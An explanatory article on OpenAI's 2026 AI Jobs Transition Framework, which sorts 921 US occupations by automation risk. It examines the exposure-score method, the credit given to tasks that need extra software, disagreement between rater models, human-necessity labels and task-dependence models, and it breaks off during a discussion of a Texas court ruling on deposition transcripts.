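# OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework: how it sorts 921 US occupations, and how to check the result

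## What OpenAI published and the ideas needed to read it

The AI Jobs Transition Framework sorts occupations by how artificial intelligence may change employment in them over the next few years. OpenAI published it in April 2026 and applied it to 921 US occupations, which include about 148 million jobs. Each occupation goes into one of four groups: high automation risk, will reorganize, grow with AI, or less immediate change. Earlier rankings of jobs mostly measured how much of the work AI could do. OpenAI's economists kept that measure and also assessed whether a person has to remain in the job and whether lower prices would lead customers to buy enough extra output to keep people employed.

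### The publications

The method first appeared in *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026), a 30-page report by Alex Martin Richmond. Richmond is a labour economist who joined OpenAI in December 2025 after leading research on labour-market trends at the Burning Glass Institute. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist since 2024 and a former economic official in the Biden administration, wrote the foreword. Axios published the first news coverage, *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom*, on 16 April. The same day, OpenAI posted a recording of a panel, *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026), in which Richmond and Chatterji discussed the usage evidence with Daniel Rock of the Wharton School and Gregor Schubert of UCLA.

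OpenAI followed with a short web summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), on 25 April. On 29 June it extended the method to the European Union with Richmond's *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (2026) and a web page, *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026). Chatterji timed the European launch to coincide with a visit to Brussels and an appearance at the European Central Bank's summit. The EU figures are close to the American ones, with 14% of employment at high automation risk (the EU report calls it "higher automation potential"), 27% in occupations that will reorganize, 12% in occupations that may grow and 47% in occupations with less immediate change.

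### The four groups

The table gives the US results. Each job count is the share multiplied by 147.9 million, the total in Richmond's flowchart. The examples come from OpenAI's web summary.

| Occupation group | Share of jobs | Approximate number | What OpenAI expects in the near term | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 26.6 million | AI could take over much of the work, and demand may not grow enough to make up for it | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
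| Will reorganize | 24% | 35.5 million | People stay for key tasks, but employment may fall | Lawyers, accountants, financial analysts |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 17.7 million | Lower costs may bring in enough new demand to raise employment | Tutors, mental-health counsellors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68.0 million | No single effect stands out yet | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

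These counts are rough. Richmond puts the total at 153.7 million jobs, or 99.7% of US employment, in the text of the report, but the flowchart in the web summary shows 152 million. She also once gives the "reorganize" share as 25%. A group's count can vary by as many as two or three million jobs depending on which total is used.

The label "will reorganize" sounds milder than Richmond's description of the group, which includes the possibility of declining employment, because each worker may get more done while demand stays about the same. Together, this group and the high-risk group account for 42% of jobs, about 62 million, in occupations where she sees some pressure towards fewer workers. News reports that lead with the 18% in the high-risk group leave out more than half of these jobs.

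The shares count jobs, but the method classifies whole occupations. For example, the United States had about 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks in 2024, and all of them carry the same label, whether they work alone in a garage or in the accounts department of a hospital chain. Lists of example occupations are also an unreliable guide to the labels. OpenAI's web summary names software developers and teachers as plausible cases of jobs that will reorganize. Nine days earlier, Axios reported on the full study and listed software developers among the jobs that could grow and teachers among those facing the least immediate change.

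Richmond describes the categories as a map of where pressure on the labour market may appear first, and writes that they "are not job-loss forecasts." The 18% is the share of jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work, nothing firmly requires a person, and extra demand looks unlikely to absorb the gain in productivity. Readers cannot infer from this figure how many jobs will be lost or when. The closest thing to a time horizon is the two to three years over which Richmond estimates the response of demand. Beyond that, she expects both the content of occupations and the borders between them to shift.

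### A job as a bundle of tasks

The framework builds on an approach that economists have used for about two decades. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask what a new technology does to each one. In National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, gives the example of a shop manager. AI tools can take over staff schedules and the inventory cycle, so the manager keeps the same job title but has more time to coach workers and solve problems.

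To apply this idea to a whole economy, researchers need a list of occupations and the tasks each involves. In the United States they generally use O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the Department of Labor. It has detailed data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements. The tasks are grouped into over 2,000 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 325 intermediate activities and then 41 general ones. The department collects the data by continually surveying workers in each occupation, and in some cases adds the views of occupation experts.

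For example, O*NET lists 28 tasks for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. Many involve handling figures and records, such as reconciling bank transactions, preparing trial balances, matching order forms with invoices and processing payroll. Others include receiving and banking cash, answering the telephone and complying with company policy. Software that prepares a flawless trial balance does one of these tasks. Whether the employer still needs the clerk depends on the other 27, how much of the week they fill, and whether someone else could do them.

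A list of this kind leaves out how tasks within a job depend on one another, which Richmond calls a critical limitation of the framework. If AI takes over some tasks, the worker may spend the freed hours doing the remaining tasks better, which makes the human part of the job more valuable. A method that adds up tasks one at a time can therefore overstate how far AI replaces people.

### What exposure to AI means

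Once a job is a list of tasks, a researcher can mark the ones that AI could help with. An occupation's exposure is the portion of its work that AI could speed up substantially. Richmond takes her scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which Eloundou, Manning and a third OpenAI researcher wrote with Daniel Rock. They asked whether access to a large language model (the type of system behind ChatGPT), or to software built on one, would cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. By their estimate, around 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected.

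Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". The same score therefore covers a tool that makes a worker more valuable and a tool that makes the worker unnecessary. A score of 80% does not mean that 80% of a job will disappear, though people tend to read it that way. Eloundou and colleagues added that technical feasibility does not guarantee higher productivity or automation, since costs, regulation and social habits also matter.

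*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economics newsletter aleximas, uses an example to show why an exposure score cannot settle how employment will change. A firm employs ten people, each of whom makes one calculator a day. New technology lets each of them make ten, and the price of a calculator falls. If customers still buy ten a day, the firm needs only one worker and the other nine lose their jobs. If the lower price raises sales to 100 a day, the firm needs all ten. At 150 a day, it has to hire five more. The technology, tasks and exposure score are the same in all three cases, so the difference in employment comes from customer demand.

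The essay gives a second reason for caution, which the framework captures less well. A job made up of twenty tasks still needs a worker after AI takes over one of them, but a job with a single core task may not. Employers also gain more from automating a job's last remaining task than one of many, because only then can they stop paying a salary. By this argument, self-driving vehicles could threaten a long-haul truck driver, whose exposure to language models is low, more than chatbots threaten a highly exposed management consultant. Richmond's measure covers only exposure to language models, so a low score does not mean a job is safe from other kinds of automation.

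### The questions the framework asks

OpenAI's answer to the weakness of exposure scores is to combine them with two further judgements, which gives three questions for each occupation.

1. Can AI do a meaningful share of the work?
2. Must a person remain at the centre of it?
3. If AI makes the service cheaper, will demand grow enough to absorb the gain in productivity?

Strain's examples in National Review illustrate the last two. AI might one day be able to do a federal judge's work, but the legal system is unlikely to let a language model hand down criminal sentences, so the judge would keep the job. Cheaper software could lead customers to order so much more of it that firms need more engineers, but cheaper management would do little to increase the employment of chief executives, because a company needs only one.

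The answers matter in combination. A lawyer may be indispensable, since someone has to represent the client and answer for the advice. But Richmond points out that the profession can still shrink if AI lets each lawyer handle far more cases and lower fees attract few new clients. A requirement for human involvement protects the role, but the number of people in it depends on demand. An occupation can therefore score high on human necessity and still be among those that will reorganize. This is the main thing the framework adds to a plain ranking by exposure.

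A fourth question, whether people already use AI for these tasks, is mainly a check on the other three. Richmond compares work-related ChatGPT use across the groups and reports about three times as much use in the high-risk occupations as in those facing less immediate pressure. In the foreword, Chatterji lists actual use as one of the elements the framework combines, but it is separate from the sorting in Richmond's introduction and in the three-question version on the web.

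### First reception and OpenAI's position

Early coverage presented the report as less alarming than other predictions. Axios put "less doom and gloom" in its headline and stressed that even in the most vulnerable occupations people use AI for only a fraction of what it could do. Chatterji told its reporter that coding tools had led more people to write more code, rather than only helping people write the same amount faster. A day later Kollmeyer, in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, for MarketWatch, contrasted the study with a Citrini Research report that had shaken markets with a scenario of collapsing white-collar employment. She described the 18% as jobs at risk of "being eliminated", a stronger claim than Richmond makes. Coverage of the EU edition was similar. Electron Libre's *OpenAI* presented Europe's transition as more about reorganizing jobs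 than automating them.

Strain's article in National Review was the most favorable of these reactions and focused the most on economics. He called the paper insightful and its approach more nuanced than exposure rankings, and he praised OpenAI's commitment to sharing what it learns from its users. He also disclosed that he had been working with the company, so his endorsement is not independent. His article is still useful as an economist's explanation of why the three questions belong together, but neither he nor the reporters tested the classifications.

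OpenAI sells the technology whose effects it is measuring, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that widespread use of AI need not mean widespread job loss. Every input that separates one group from another also comes at least partly from OpenAI. Researchers mostly from OpenAI produced the exposure scores. Richmond obtained the judgements about human necessity and demand by asking GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The usage figures come from aggregated, anonymized ChatGPT conversations that outsiders could not examine when the report came out.

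In October 2026, the company released part of that record as downloadable data on how consumers in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for work activities. The data, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), cover 165 of the 325 intermediate activities in O*NET. Researchers can use the data to follow broad patterns across countries and over time, but they are less detailed than the task-by-task matching Richmond used for her comparison.

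## Measuring how much of a job AI could do

Richmond answered the framework's first question by adding up the 2023 task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of the working week. Jobs that score too low go into the group with less immediate change. The other 54% go on to the questions about human necessity and demand.

### Rating a single task

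The raters imagined a worker of average skill with a laptop, the usual software and access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. The rubric described a model that reads and writes text, handles about 2,000 words of context and has no information from the past year unless the worker supplies it. Raters judged whether this help would halve the time a task takes without changing the quality of the work. They could treat quality as unchanged if the recipient would not notice or care that AI had helped. Their answers fall into four classes.

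| Class | Meaning | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model would not halve the time, or quality would fall | Repairing faulty products after an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone could halve the time | Translating text, writing code, summarizing a medium-length document |
| E2, exposure through software | The model alone may not be enough, but software built on it could halve the time | Negotiating a contract, searching a company's own records |
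| E3, exposure through images | The time falls substantially if the system can also handle images | Reading text from PDFs, editing digital images |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for their analysis, so a task is directly exposed, exposed only with extra software, or not exposed.

They called the 50% threshold, which was easy for raters to apply, "somewhat arbitrary", and set it high because they expected AI to save less time in practice than raters guessed. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) requires a time saving of only 25% beyond what existing productivity tools achieve, and finds that nearly all British jobs are somewhat exposed but only a minority are highly exposed. A task that AI shortens by a third counts as exposed in the British index but not in OpenAI's framework.

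Some judgements in the rubric look generous. One worked example is a computer scientist's task of applying theory to create new technology, which the rubric marks as directly exposed because a model can learn the theory in training. This implies that a 2023 chatbot could halve the time it takes to invent something. The rubric is much stricter about tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, which it places in E0. The exposure scores therefore probably already include part of what Richmond later assesses as human necessity, which lowers them for jobs with a lot of face-to-face work.

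### Who did the rating

There are two sets of ratings. For the human set, Eloundou and colleagues labelled the activities that clearly need physical effort or dexterity. Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI's alignment work labelled the rest, along with some individual tasks. These contractors knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and they mostly could not see which job an activity belonged to. Not seeing the job is a problem when O*NET uses one activity for very different work. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who hands over money and an online merchant who works entirely on a screen.

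An early version of GPT-4 produced the other set by rating every task together with its occupation. Eloundou and colleagues adjusted the wording of its instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels.

Humans and GPT-4 agreed in 80.8% of cases on whether a task was directly exposed, meaning that a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes. But each gave that label to only about one task in seven, so raters who handed it out at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The published averages imply that GPT-4 also gave the label to only around a third of the tasks that humans had marked as directly exposed. Agreement was much further above chance on the broader question of whether a model could halve the time with or without extra software, at 82.1% compared with about 50% expected by chance.

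The two sets of ratings still differ for the most exposed jobs. On the broad question, human raters found 15 occupations in which every task was exposed. GPT-4 found 86, including accountants, journalists and legal secretaries. Richmond does not say which set she used.

### From tasks to an occupation's score

To turn task ratings into a score for a whole job, an analyst has to decide how much credit to give tasks that need extra software. Call this weight d, with a value between 0 and 1. The score is then

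**exposure = share of time directly exposed + d × share of time exposed only with extra software**

Suppose a worker spends 30% of the week on directly exposed tasks, 30% on tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software, and 40% on tasks with no exposure. If d = 0, the job scores 30%. If d = 0.5, the software-dependent tasks add 15 points, for a score of 45%. If d = 1, they add all 30 points, for a score of 60%.

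Eloundou and colleagues published all three versions and treated d = 0.5 as the main one, because companies have to invest in extra tools before they get the benefit. On GPT-4's ratings, the average occupation scores 14% at d = 0, 34% at d = 0.5 and 55% at d = 1. On the human ratings, it scores 14%, 30% and 46%.

The weight d also affects which jobs rank highest. A job with half its time directly exposed and the other half not exposed scores 50% whatever the value of d. A job with 10% of its time directly exposed and 70% dependent on extra software scores 10%, 45% or 80% when d is 0, 0.5 or 1. It therefore ranks below the first job when d is 0.5 and above it when d is 1. An analyst who lowers d cannot undo the effect just by lowering the cut-off for a high score, because different jobs would pass.

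Tasks also need their own weights. Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks that O*NET lists as core twice as heavily as supplemental ones. Richmond weights tasks by the time workers spend on them, which comes closer to measuring a share of the working week. She does not explain how she estimated those times, and leaves further details of the method to a technical appendix.

### OpenAI's choice to give full credit

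Richmond does not use the symbol d, but her description of the method amounts to d = 1. She counts a task as exposed if the earlier research judged that language models could affect it "either with additional tools or directly through the model itself". Her averages also suggest d = 1. Weighted by employment, the exposure scores of her four groups average about 54%. That is close to GPT-4's 2023 average of 55% at full credit and far from its 34% at half credit, although the 2023 averages weight all occupations equally. The share of jobs that pass the first test is also 54%, but this is a coincidence.

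*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), an MIT study published in November, shows how much this choice affects the results. It counts the US workers whose occupations score above 0.5, first using the 2023 ratings and then using two new sets that the researchers created, one of them fitted to data on how people use Anthropic's Claude.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 ratings (millions of workers) | New ratings, not fitted to Claude use | New ratings, fitted to Claude use |
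|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half (d = 0.5) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full (d = 1) | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Using the 2023 ratings, the count with full credit is more than thirteen times the count with no credit. The three figures correspond to about 4%, 28% and 57% of the workers in the May 2021 employment data the study uses.

The 54% of jobs that pass OpenAI's first test is close to the 57% at full credit and about twice the 28% at half credit. This comparison is an inference, because Richmond's cut-off for high exposure may not be 0.5 and her employment figures and task weights are different. But if it is roughly right, giving half credit without changing the cut-off would move about half of the jobs in the other three groups into the group with less immediate change, even though AI would be just as capable.

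There is a good case for giving more than half credit today, because many tasks that needed extra software in 2023 no longer do. The rubric's examples of missing software included a tool that finds current facts on the internet and one that summarizes documents longer than 2,000 words, and chatbots now do both. Mouchel and colleagues assume in their 2026 rubric that the standard system can browse the web, fill in forms and work inside ordinary office programs.

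Giving full credit means also assuming that the rest of the software will arrive. Some of it depends on connections to a company's private databases, and some depends on other people changing their habits. According to the rubric, for example, AI could speed up contract negotiations only if the parties agreed to use it. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give such tasks, because the answer depends on what the index is for. That is true of software that doesn't exist yet, but researchers can check which tools are already on sale. Some credit for unfinished tools makes sense in a framework that looks two or three years ahead. OpenAI could help readers judge the effect of this choice by also publishing its four shares at half credit.

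### Rating the tasks again in 2026

Mouchel and colleagues also collected new ratings, using seven AI models from six developers to rate 18,796 combinations of task and occupation. All seven are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so other researchers can repeat the ratings. The models applied the same halving test to an up-to-date system. In one version, they also received up to five relevant passages from recent news and research, six O*NET measures of working conditions, and an instruction to split each task into parts and judge it by the part that takes most of the time.

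With this extra context, six of the seven models marked more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had in 2023. But they rated only 12% to 24% of tasks as needing extra software or images, compared with 41.4% in 2023. As a result, the new counts in the table are higher than the old ones when software-dependent tasks get no credit, and much lower when they get full credit.

The added context greatly reduced the estimate, even before any fitting to Claude use. At half credit, the seven models placed 69.0 million workers in highly exposed occupations without the context and 39.0 million with it. The models rated the same tasks both times, but with different material to read and different requirements for how to reason.

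In the version fitted to Claude use, at half credit, scores changed most for jobs where the 2023 ratings seem to have misjudged the main obstacle. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general pediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Scores mostly fell for jobs with physical work or real-time interaction and rose for jobs built around documents and analysis.

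The downward revisions matter more for OpenAI's framework. A task that moves from needing extra software to being directly exposed gains value under the half-credit rule, but under the full-credit rule it already had the highest possible value. Richmond's scores may therefore already include much of the rise for paralegals. A task that moves to no exposure loses its value under either rule.

Court reporters also show how easily the framework's first two questions overlap. Richmond treats them as highly exposed workers who keep their jobs because most jurisdictions require a person to certify the transcript. The MIT rubric puts tasks in E0 if they require a regulated in-person sign-off, so such a legal requirement can lower the exposure score itself. Using the MIT scores unchanged in OpenAI's framework could therefore count the same requirement twice.

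It is hard to say which set of ratings is more accurate. One test compares them with a separate classification of tasks as physical or non-physical, because a language model should help less with physical work. For a random pair with one task of each kind, the 2023 ratings score the non-physical task higher about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. The new ratings do so 87% to 92% of the time. Part of this advantage comes from the new ratings' finer scale. When both sets are limited to the same three values, the new version fitted to Claude use does worse than the 2023 ratings.

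The new index has weaknesses, so it should not simply replace the old one. Its raters are fairly small models judging what larger models can do, so their ratings may be too low, and Mouchel and colleagues did not have people who do the jobs check them independently. The fitted version also gives half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings. It assigns no exposure to almost a quarter of the tasks for which the data already show Claude use. These scores may not all be mistakes, since some of that use may save less than half the time, but they show that a low score does not mean AI is useless for a task.

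### How far the answer depends on the rater

AI models now do much of this rating, so a user of the scores needs to know whether another model would have given similar ones. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three frontier models the 2023 rubric and identical tasks. The average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57%. The choice of rater also changed the estimated effect of exposure on employment in US counties, from significantly negative with one rater to positive but not significant with another.

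Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* compared ratings from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and the original GPT-4. Depending on the model, the average share of a job's tasks that AI could do ranged from 14% to 51%. One model rated 3% of occupations as high-risk, while another rated 51% that way. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, but Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

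Part of the 3.6-fold gap may come from comparing old models with new ones, since the 14% at the bottom of the range is also the average that GPT-4 gave for direct exposure in 2023. Yin's comment in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) also describes the range in terms of direct exposure. If the range does measure direct exposure, the finding is less damaging to OpenAI's scores, which also include software-dependent tasks, because humans and GPT-4 agreed much better on that broader measure. It would still be a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace d = 1 with a stricter rule, because results seem to depend more on who applies the definition of exposure as it gets stricter.

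Ratings from different models are sometimes closer than this. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 a different rubric, about what AI can learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They rated 17,951 combinations of task and occupation, and their average scores for occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. All three gave a score of zero to about 43% of tasks. The scores may be closer because the question was better specified or because the newer models have become more alike. In either case, similar scores could still contain the same errors.

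Yin and colleagues also call the method circular because it uses AI to measure what AI can do. The objection is fair, but human raters miss things too, as the 2023 contractors did when they judged work they had never done. Yin and colleagues recommend publishing a range of estimates from several methods. Richmond gives only one score per occupation, although she could have produced a simple range from the 2023 human and GPT-4 ratings.

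### Whether the scores measure more than desk work

A different criticism is that exposure scores may just measure how much mental work a job involves. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared the GPT-4 ratings from 2023 with indices of cognitive and manual ability across 773 occupations. Exposure had a correlation of 0.70 with the cognitive index and −0.83 with the manual one. (A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.) Better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed, but Rai found that among jobs with similar cognitive content, the more exposed ones pay less.

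A sound measure should show some link between exposure and mental work, because language models work with text and cannot lift or repair anything. The cognitive index also leaves about half of the variation in exposure unexplained, since the correlation is 0.70. Within mental work, Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs that rely on writing and programming scored higher, while jobs that rely on science and critical thinking scored lower. Rai contrasts the GPT-4 ratings with a score based on the text of AI patents, which has almost no correlation with those ratings and only a weak one with cognitive content. Exposure scores therefore need not follow cognitive content, but this does not make the patent score a better guide to language models, and Rai notes that the patent score's validity is untested.

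The criticism applies more strongly to a high or low label than to the full range of scores. If exposure largely follows the line between desk work and manual work, a cut-off will mostly separate accountants from roofers, a difference that is obvious without a study. It is much less useful for identifying which accountants or analysts are most at risk. OpenAI's framework makes that distinction mainly through its judgements about human necessity and demand, for which there is less evidence.

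### What ratings from 2023 miss

The 2023 scores remain in wide use, and Lund and colleagues complain that the original caveats often get lost when other researchers build on the scores. The list of tasks has also changed since 2023, as twelve quarterly O*NET updates have added some tasks and dropped others. The MIT researchers Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argue in an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), that exposure scores quickly lose their validity and need regular rechecking.

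The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how fast AI has improved. It measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete to an acceptable standard, rather than relying on people's guesses about what AI could do. Lund and colleagues report that the best agent completed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. The best result rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, while the ratings behind OpenAI's framework stayed the same.

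These percentages cannot directly replace the old scores, because the index does not follow O*NET's list of tasks and covers only projects that a freelancer can deliver remotely. It therefore provides little information about the work of a receptionist or a nurse. The exposure scores from 2023 are also not all too low just because AI has improved since then. Whether they should be raised or lowered depends on how researchers put the question. In the MIT study, the average task score at half credit was 0.348 on the 2023 ratings. The seven newer models, before any fitting to Claude use, gave 0.465 without the extra context and 0.311 with it.

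The clearer problem is that the halving test gives a task full marks once AI can cut the time it takes by half, so further progress doesn't change the score. This mattered less in 2023, when models rarely finished a piece of work alone. Now that agents complete whole projects, the test misses much of the difference between helping a worker and replacing one. Payroll gets the same score whether software halves the time a bookkeeping clerk spends on it or does all of it, even though in the second case the employer no longer needs anyone to run it.

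## Deciding whether a job still needs a person

Software that can run a payroll without help eliminates a clerk's job only if the employer has no other reason to keep a clerk. Richmond's second question is whether such reasons exist. She calls them human necessity, and the framework uses them to sort exposed occupations that are not expected to grow. Occupations with a strong need for a person go into the group that will reorganize, while those with a weak need usually go into the high-risk group.

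### Three reasons to keep a person

Richmond recognizes three kinds of necessity. Physical necessity covers work that requires action in the real world, such as bedside care, field inspection or plumbing. Regulatory or accountability-based necessity applies when a licensed person must approve or decide something, or when somebody must answer for the result. Relational necessity covers services that people value for the human contact itself, such as teaching, counselling or caregiving.

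Many jobs need a person for more than one reason, but each gets a single category. Richmond puts physical necessity first, then regulatory, then relational. A midwife works in person, carries professional responsibility and depends on the mother's trust. Because physical necessity comes first, Richmond labels the job physical in the EU edition.

She does not apply this order consistently. She writes that teachers must be physically present in the classroom, yet she classes them as relational. The EU edition also classes crisis social workers as relational, although she notes that they carry professional accountability, which ranks higher. Nurses are a relational example in one passage of the US report but are classed as physical in the EU edition. These inconsistencies do not move any occupation between groups, because the sorting depends only on whether the need for a person is strong or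 weak. They matter more for judging how long that need will last.

The framework uses a strict version of the measure that does not count a customer's preference for dealing with people. It therefore does not classify customer service as work that needs a person. Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do nearly all the work of a representative who deals with customers remotely, though she acknowledges that many callers would still rather talk to a person.

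A preference is hard to distinguish from a relational necessity, since Richmond also says that relational necessity rests largely on what people prefer today. The difference seems to be whether the relationship is part of what the customer is buying. Parents want a teacher who knows their child, while someone who calls a phone company mostly wants the bill corrected. The distinction is reasonable, but a company that loses customers when a chatbot answers the phone has a sound business reason to keep its staff, which the strict measure doesn't count.

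### How the test applies to five occupations

Court reporters take down what people say in legal proceedings and produce the official transcript. Some measures rank them among the five most exposed occupations, though the MIT ratings put them much lower. Richmond expects them to keep a role because most jurisdictions require a person to certify each transcript. In California, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 882 (Papan)* (2026), official reporters must certify that their transcripts are correct, and a certified transcript serves as evidence of what happened in court unless someone disproves it. The state also requires these reporters to hold a licence, which software cannot do even if it produces the same words.

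Similarly, lawyers are still needed because regulation bars AI from many parts of legal work. AI can help nurses with documentation and compiling information, but a person still has to examine and treat patients and take responsibility for their safety. Teachers can hand lesson plans and some grading to AI, but they still have to supervise the children.

Software developers have much weaker protection. Richmond points to two less exposed developer tasks in O*NET, training users and meeting with management, but adds that AI can now do these in some formats. She names no licence or physical duty that would keep a developer in the job. Their place in the framework depends mainly on whether cheaper software creates enough new work.

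### How an occupation gets its label

Richmond writes in the main text that she asked GPT-5.4 to categorize each occupation, but in the methodology appendix she writes that she applied structured rules to occupational titles and descriptions. Both descriptions can be true if GPT-5.4 applied the rules, but she does not say that it did.

Anyone repeating the exercise with fixed rules would get the same answer every time, but a language model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt or the version of the model, as it did with the exposure ratings. The report contains neither the rules nor the prompt, and Richmond does not compare the labels with the judgement of people who know the jobs. Titles and short descriptions also provide little information for answering a legal question, since they may not mention who has to sign what, and the answer can differ from state to state.

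A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how much of the job needs a person. Suppose a transcript takes ten hours to type and three hours to check and certify. If software does the typing, every transcript still needs a reporter, but one reporter can handle more than four times as many. The job would get the same label if the law required a person for all thirteen hours.

It also treats everyone in an occupation alike. A lawyer who argues in court gets the same answer as one who reviews documents all day, although clients and judges insist on a person far more for court work. Because Richmond records only one reason for each job, readers cannot tell which jobs would still need a person if that reason disappeared. If robots could do the physical work of both jobs, licensing and the duty of care would still be reasons to need a nurse, but there might be no other reason to need a warehouse worker.

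### When tasks depend on one another

Richmond warns that scoring tasks one by one can overstate how far AI replaces people, and she cites in support two economics papers on how tasks fit together.

The first is *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026). Economists use "O-ring" to describe work in which one bad part spoils the whole, after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

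Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has six hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the three qualities multiplied together, so two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Software then takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did. The worker now spends three hours on each of the other two, and output more than doubles, to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. A method that adds up tasks would show only that AI can do a third of the job.

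Even if the software's quality were only 0.89, less than half the worker's old standard, output would still be about 8. If software at the original quality of 2 takes over a second task, the worker can spend all six hours on the last one, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 6 = 24. If the software takes over the last task too, output falls back to 8. The employer saves a salary but loses two thirds of the output, so keeping a person on the last task can be worth a lot.

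In general, if the worker has h hours for n tasks and software does k of them at quality q, output changes as follows:

**before: (h/n)ⁿ  after: qᵏ × (h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ**

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. They also find that pay can rise when a job is partly automated, because the remaining human tasks are worth more.

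However, more valuable work does not necessarily mean more jobs. If 1,000 workers each produce 8 units and customers want no more than 8,000 in total, an employer whose workers can now produce 18 units each needs only about 444 of them. Simply removing a third of the working time would have left 667. The extra productivity protects jobs only if customers want more of the service or will pay for a better one. Gans's plain-language essay *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes both outcomes for lawyers. Freed from document review, they may spend more time on strategy and serve clients better, or there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

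The protection can also end suddenly. A reader commenting on the aleximas essay about this model points out that a firm may see little reason to automate a job's last task until software can do all the others. Workers would then become steadily more valuable until the job disappeared. Gans, more cautiously, says wages become hard to predict once full automation is a credible option.

The second paper Richmond cites, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), models a job as a sequence of steps. If AI does a single step, a person has to check the result, but if it does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. Each added step makes failure more likely but does not lengthen the check.

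For example, suppose AI gets each of three steps right 90% of the time, and each check takes 30 minutes. Checking every step separately takes about 100 minutes on average, including repeats. If AI does all three steps in a chain with one check at the end, it succeeds 73% of the time and needs about 41 minutes of checking on average. Now suppose a person could do the middle step by hand in 20 minutes, less than the 33 minutes needed to check AI's work on that step alone. The firm would still give that step to AI, because using a person would mean checking the first and last steps separately, bringing the total to about 87 minutes.

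This result complicates Richmond's warning. Firms have a reason to automate even tasks that people do better when those tasks are part of a chain, so a task-by-task score can also understate substitution. Whether it does depends on where the exposed tasks fall in the working day. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. Much of a lecturer's exposed work is in one block of preparation, which AI can do as a chain. A tutor switches constantly between explaining, asking questions and diagnosing mistakes, so handing over the exposed steps saves less.

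Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for this by combining the human exposure ratings from 2023 with data on Claude use. The steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI for fewer steps when the exposed ones were more scattered. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they had a language model supply it, but the findings also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order. The study did not measure what happened to people's jobs.

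A legal sign-off requirement covers only the last step of a job. If the law requires a court reporter to certify the finished transcript but not to type it, the earlier steps can still be automated.

### How long each reason may last

Court rulings in 2026 exposed gaps in the legal protection. In the Texas case, a man suing his former employer used Skribe to transcribe a deposition, which is testimony that lawyers take before trial. Skribe turns video into text using speech recognition and a transcriptionist who is not a certified reporter. The trial court threw out the transcript. Chief Justice Blacklock (2026) held in *In re Patrick Hughey* that this was a mistake. When no stenographer takes down a deposition, Texas law lets the parties produce the transcript by any reliable means, and anyone who objects has to show that the method or the transcript is unreliable.

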